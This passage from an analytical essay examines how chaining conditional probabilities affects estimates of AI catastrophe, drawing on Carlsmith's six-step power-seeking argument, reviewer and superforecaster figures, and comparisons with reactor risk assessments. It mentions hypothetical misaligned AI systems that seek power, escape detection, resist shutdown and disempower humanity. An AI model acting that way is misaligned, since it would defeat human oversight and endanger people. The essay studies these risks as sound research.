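| Product | 6% | | 33% |

Multiplying 0.50, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90 gives the right answer, so the chained method is sound. But few people who began at 50% would feel comfortable assigning 0.89 and 0.90 to the last two steps. An estimator who understood the problem but moved only halfway towards the correct values would get 16%, half the true figure.

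The error grows with the number of steps. With six steps in the same two worlds, the naive product is 1.6% and the correct figure is 27%, 17 times as high. The error is much smaller if the hidden fact matters less. If each step has a probability of 0.6 in the hard world and 0.4 in the easy one, the correct figure for four steps is 7.8% and the naive product is 6%.

This is the same effect as with the two valves that shared one unknown failure rate, where the failure of the first valve raised the chance that the second would fail. The possible underestimate is smaller here because the steps are more probable. If Carlsmith had ignored dependence and used the overall probability of each step, the true figure could have been at most 40%, his lowest input, which is eight times his product. For the pair of backup pumps, the limit was a factor of 100.

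Dependence can also make a chained estimate too high. Carlsmith expects that serious failures by AI systems would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Suppose that power-seeking that had already done $1 trillion of damage would have a 40% chance of going on to disempower humanity if nobody reacted, but that half the time governments would react strongly and cut that chance to 10%. The fifth probability should then be 25%, and the product falls from 5.1% to 3.2%.

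### What the reviewers' answers show

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report, and most of them gave their own probabilities for the six steps. One commentator calculated the correlation between reviewers' probabilities for each of the 15 pairs of steps. Thirteen of the correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high probability to one step also tended to give a high probability to the other. If each correlation had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the probability of 13 or more positive results would have been 0.4%.

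The same commentator said this calculation deserved almost no trust. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same six sets of answers. To get a complete table, he had left out one reviewer and spread another's combined probabilities evenly over several steps. The 0.4% is the chance of seeing the data if there is no pattern, not the chance that there is no pattern. He also wondered whether he would have reported the result if it had gone against his argument.

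Even if the correlations were solid, they would also be weak evidence against Carlsmith's method. They compare different people, so they would be positive if some reviewers were more worried than others at every step, and reviewers who differ in this way can still condition each answer correctly.

The correlations matter more to a reader who wants to combine the reviews. Nine reviewers answered all six questions. Averaging their answers to each question and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, close to Carlsmith's own figure. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. The second calculation is right for someone who thinks one of the nine is correct but does not know which, because it keeps each reviewer's answers together. However, two reviewers account for almost three-quarters of the 11.2%, and the median product is only 3.5%. A few high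 values largely determine the mean, as with the lognormal failure rates in reactor assessments.

A test by the forecasting company Good Judgment bears more directly on estimates of AI catastrophe. The company asked superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, for the probability of each of the six steps and for the overall chance that all six would come true. By May 2023 their combined answers for the steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but their overall answer was 1%, five times as high.

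The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, though it has at least two other explanations. The combined answers were medians, and the median of a group's products need not equal the product of the group's medians. A forecaster who thinks an event very unlikely may also write 1% because smaller numbers are hard to tell apart. Nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth. The superforecasters' 1% was well below Carlsmith's 5%, although they thought the first three steps were more likely than he did. They disagreed with him mainly about whether misaligned systems would do great damage and whether that damage would disempower humanity.

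### Where the analogy with engineering holds

The steps of an AI catastrophe, like the parts of a reactor, can share causes. Barrett and Baum saw very fast improvement as a threat to two protections at once, and it affects at least the third, fourth and fifth steps of Carlsmith's chain. Commercial or military competition would increase both the incentive to build the systems and the temptation to deploy them before they were safe. An engineer who overlooks a shared cause can go back to the failure records and estimate a beta factor, but the AI chain has no such records, so the estimator has to rely on imagination to correct for one.

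Like engineering risk assessments, chained estimates of AI catastrophe also omit some routes to failure. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he studied, because one could happen without all six steps. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking by AI, such as those caused by people using AI systems to do harm.

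The routes left out of a chain can be larger than the chain. Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of a philosophy blogger, multiplied five probabilities in a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

These are the chances that people build superintelligent AI, that ordinary training does not align it, that better methods do not align it either, that no near miss leads people to shut it down, and that it can then kill or disempower everyone. He put the risk from people misusing such AI at 8%, so quoting 2.6% as his estimate of the total danger from AI would be the same mistake as treating a core damage frequency for one reactor and a limited set of hazards as the total risk.

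Overconfidence in the inputs can also make chained AI estimates too low, but in a different way than in reactor assessments. Carlsmith's inputs lie between 40% and 95%, which leaves no room for the long tails that mattered for reactors. Errors in the same direction at every step matter more. Lowering every input by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising every input by ten points (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely should use their average, 7.1%, instead of Carlsmith's 5.1%.

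Reluctance to write down extreme numbers has a larger effect. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of all six is 74%. An estimator who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% instead gets 26%. Carlsmith recognized this problem and rewrote his argument with three steps to check his answer. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent and was already used to the six steps.

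### Where the analogy breaks down

The engineering estimates that proved too low because of shared causes usually multiplied probabilities as though failures were independent. AI chains such as Carlsmith's estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and his reasoning shows that he updates on those earlier steps. He writes that the chance of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once one assumes strong incentives and a difficult alignment problem. In the three-step version, which no longer assumes strong incentives, he lowered the alignment step from 40% to 35%. Given his 80% chance of strong incentives, this implies a chance of only about 15% for that step without them. A reader may think his updates are too small, but he does account for the dependence between steps.

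Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes that argument against Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had said he was conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages, and that errors run both ways because people also forget to multiply. Harms replied that claiming to condition on earlier failures does not mean one has done it. He objected in particular to the blogger's remark that an outside view leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. Using a generic figure for each step discards what the estimator should have learned from the earlier ones. Harms's objection is reasonable, but he identifies a risk of error and does not estimate how far off the 2.6% is.

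The steps in the AI estimates also have no failure data. Engineers could check WASH-1400's figure for backup feedwater because plants had reported failures. Whether there will be strong incentives to build power-seeking systems is a one-time question, with no earlier cases from which to calculate a rate. Without failure data, the main way of finding errors in the estimates is unavailable, but this does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

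Without data, people's estimates vary enormously. The reviewers' overall estimates ran from about 1 in 5 million to above 77%. The lowest came from a reviewer who gave the alignment step a probability of 0.1% and the disempowerment step 0.5%. Correcting by a factor of five would do little to resolve a disagreement this wide, and it would not make sense for every estimate, because five times 77% is more than 100%.

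Many of the lowest engineering figures, such as those for the Shuttle, also came from people who had an interest in keeping them low. The people who build AI have a similar interest, but they did not produce Carlsmith's chain. He writes that the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected for being concerned about them", and that he is too. Bentham's Bulldog gives one of the lower figures, but he calls even a 2.6% chance of extinction insane and urges readers to work on alignment. If motives have biased these estimates, the bias may have been upward.

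A chain can also overstate a risk because some of its premises are doubtful or because it leaves out a chance to recover. Bentham's Bulldog included a 60% chance that people would respond to a near miss by shutting the dangerous AI down. Without that stage, his 2.6% estimate would have been 6.5%. Carlsmith doubts his own scenario more broadly, because it feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussing them had considered. The formula for flawed arguments can therefore raise or lower a 5% estimate.

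### Which outcome needs every step?

Reactor assessments estimate the chance that all the steps needed for an accident will occur. The Apollo estimate instead covered the steps needed for a successful mission, so cautious figures for each step made disaster look too likely.

Giving moderate probabilities to each step in a chain can lower or raise the estimated chance of AI catastrophe, depending on whether the steps are required for catastrophe or for avoiding it. Suppose someone has no firm views and gives 80% to each of six steps. The chance of catastrophe is 26% if all six must happen to cause one, and 74% if all six must happen to avoid one.

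*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws this contrast between Carlsmith, whose model needs all six conditions, and Soares, who holds that any one of several conditions could cause the catastrophe. Harms gives an extreme example of a chain built around survival. Someone might reason that humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. With a 99% chance of survival each year, picked only because it sounds reasonable, the chance of catastrophe is

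1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Harms offered this as a warning against generic figures, but it also shows that long chains do not always make catastrophe look unlikely.

Different parts of the problem need different structures. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, then survival requires every developer to be careful. If a dangerous system would also have to escape detection, resist being shut down and overpower other AI systems, then catastrophe requires several steps too. A fault tree can represent both, with an OR gate across developers and an AND gate beneath each one. Barrett and Baum's tree has an undecided "AND/OR?" gate, which shows that the choice can be hard even for a single set of safety measures.

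Soares, who works at MIRI, gave his own probabilities for the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Comparing them with Carlsmith's suggests how much of the disagreement over Carlsmith's number comes from the form of the argument.

| Step (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build the systems | 65% | 85% |
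| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Soares thought 77% a bit too low, partly because he had not allowed properly for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe might not fit all three steps. But he and Carlsmith used the same chain, and their results differ by a factor of 17. Almost all of the difference comes from the second and third steps, and Soares took it as a sign that they disagree significantly about AI. He believes, for example, that a system with good enough reasoning could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, perhaps through tiny self-copying machines. Carlsmith finds this harder to imagine without such new technology or almost unlimited hacking ability. Reactor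 accident records can't be used to determine which of them is right about that.

### Who has used the engineering record?

The argument over the multiple-stage fallacy has mostly drawn on cases outside engineering. Yudkowsky relied on an election and Kaufman on business. One exception began with a draft paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the prospect of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. They wrote that Norman Rasmussen, who led the WASH-1400 reactor safety study, had correctly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed. They were using the study as an example of successful foresight, not as a warning about underestimated probabilities.

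*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a post written for a project on whether we can know what to do about AI, checked the example and found it had little relevance to that question. Many people were already worried about reactor accidents, the problem belonged to one narrow technical field, and WASH-1400 contained a huge number of small predictions instead of a few striking ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon left the passage out of their final paper, partly because they had not had time to check it.

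The second and third reasons also bear on whether AI estimates are too low. WASH-1400 dealt with pumps and valves that engineers understood, so its errors may not be a good guide to errors in estimates for machines that nobody has built. With so many predictions to choose from, a reader can find striking failures as easily as striking successes.

The post did touch on the accuracy of the number by comparing WASH-1400's predicted rate of core damage with the roughly 500 years of reactor operation before Three Mile Island. It acknowledged that the result could be a fluke, but called that unlikely if Chernobyl had the same cause. Readers objected that the causes were completely different, since Chernobyl had an unusually unsafe Soviet design and its operators were running an experiment at the time. The dispute was over whether the two accidents belong in the same count, and AI forecasters would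 face the same difficulty with any early AI accident.

Other work on AI risk has borrowed fault trees from engineering without considering how accurate their estimates proved. Jackson and colleagues come closest to claiming that estimates of AI risk are too low, but their argument depends on how analysts build models of AI risk, not on the history of reactor accidents.

It is hard to find a detailed argument for raising AI estimates because reactor or Shuttle assessments were too low, or for lowering them because the Apollo estimate was too pessimistic. Either argument would have to explain why errors in one field should carry over to another. A sensible place to start would be to collect more examples of the method succeeding or failing, as Kaufman requested in 2016. The engineering cases could be included, but they mostly concern rare failures of physical equipment. Forecasts that chained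 together several fairly likely social and technical steps, and whose outcomes are now known, would be a closer match to the AI estimates.
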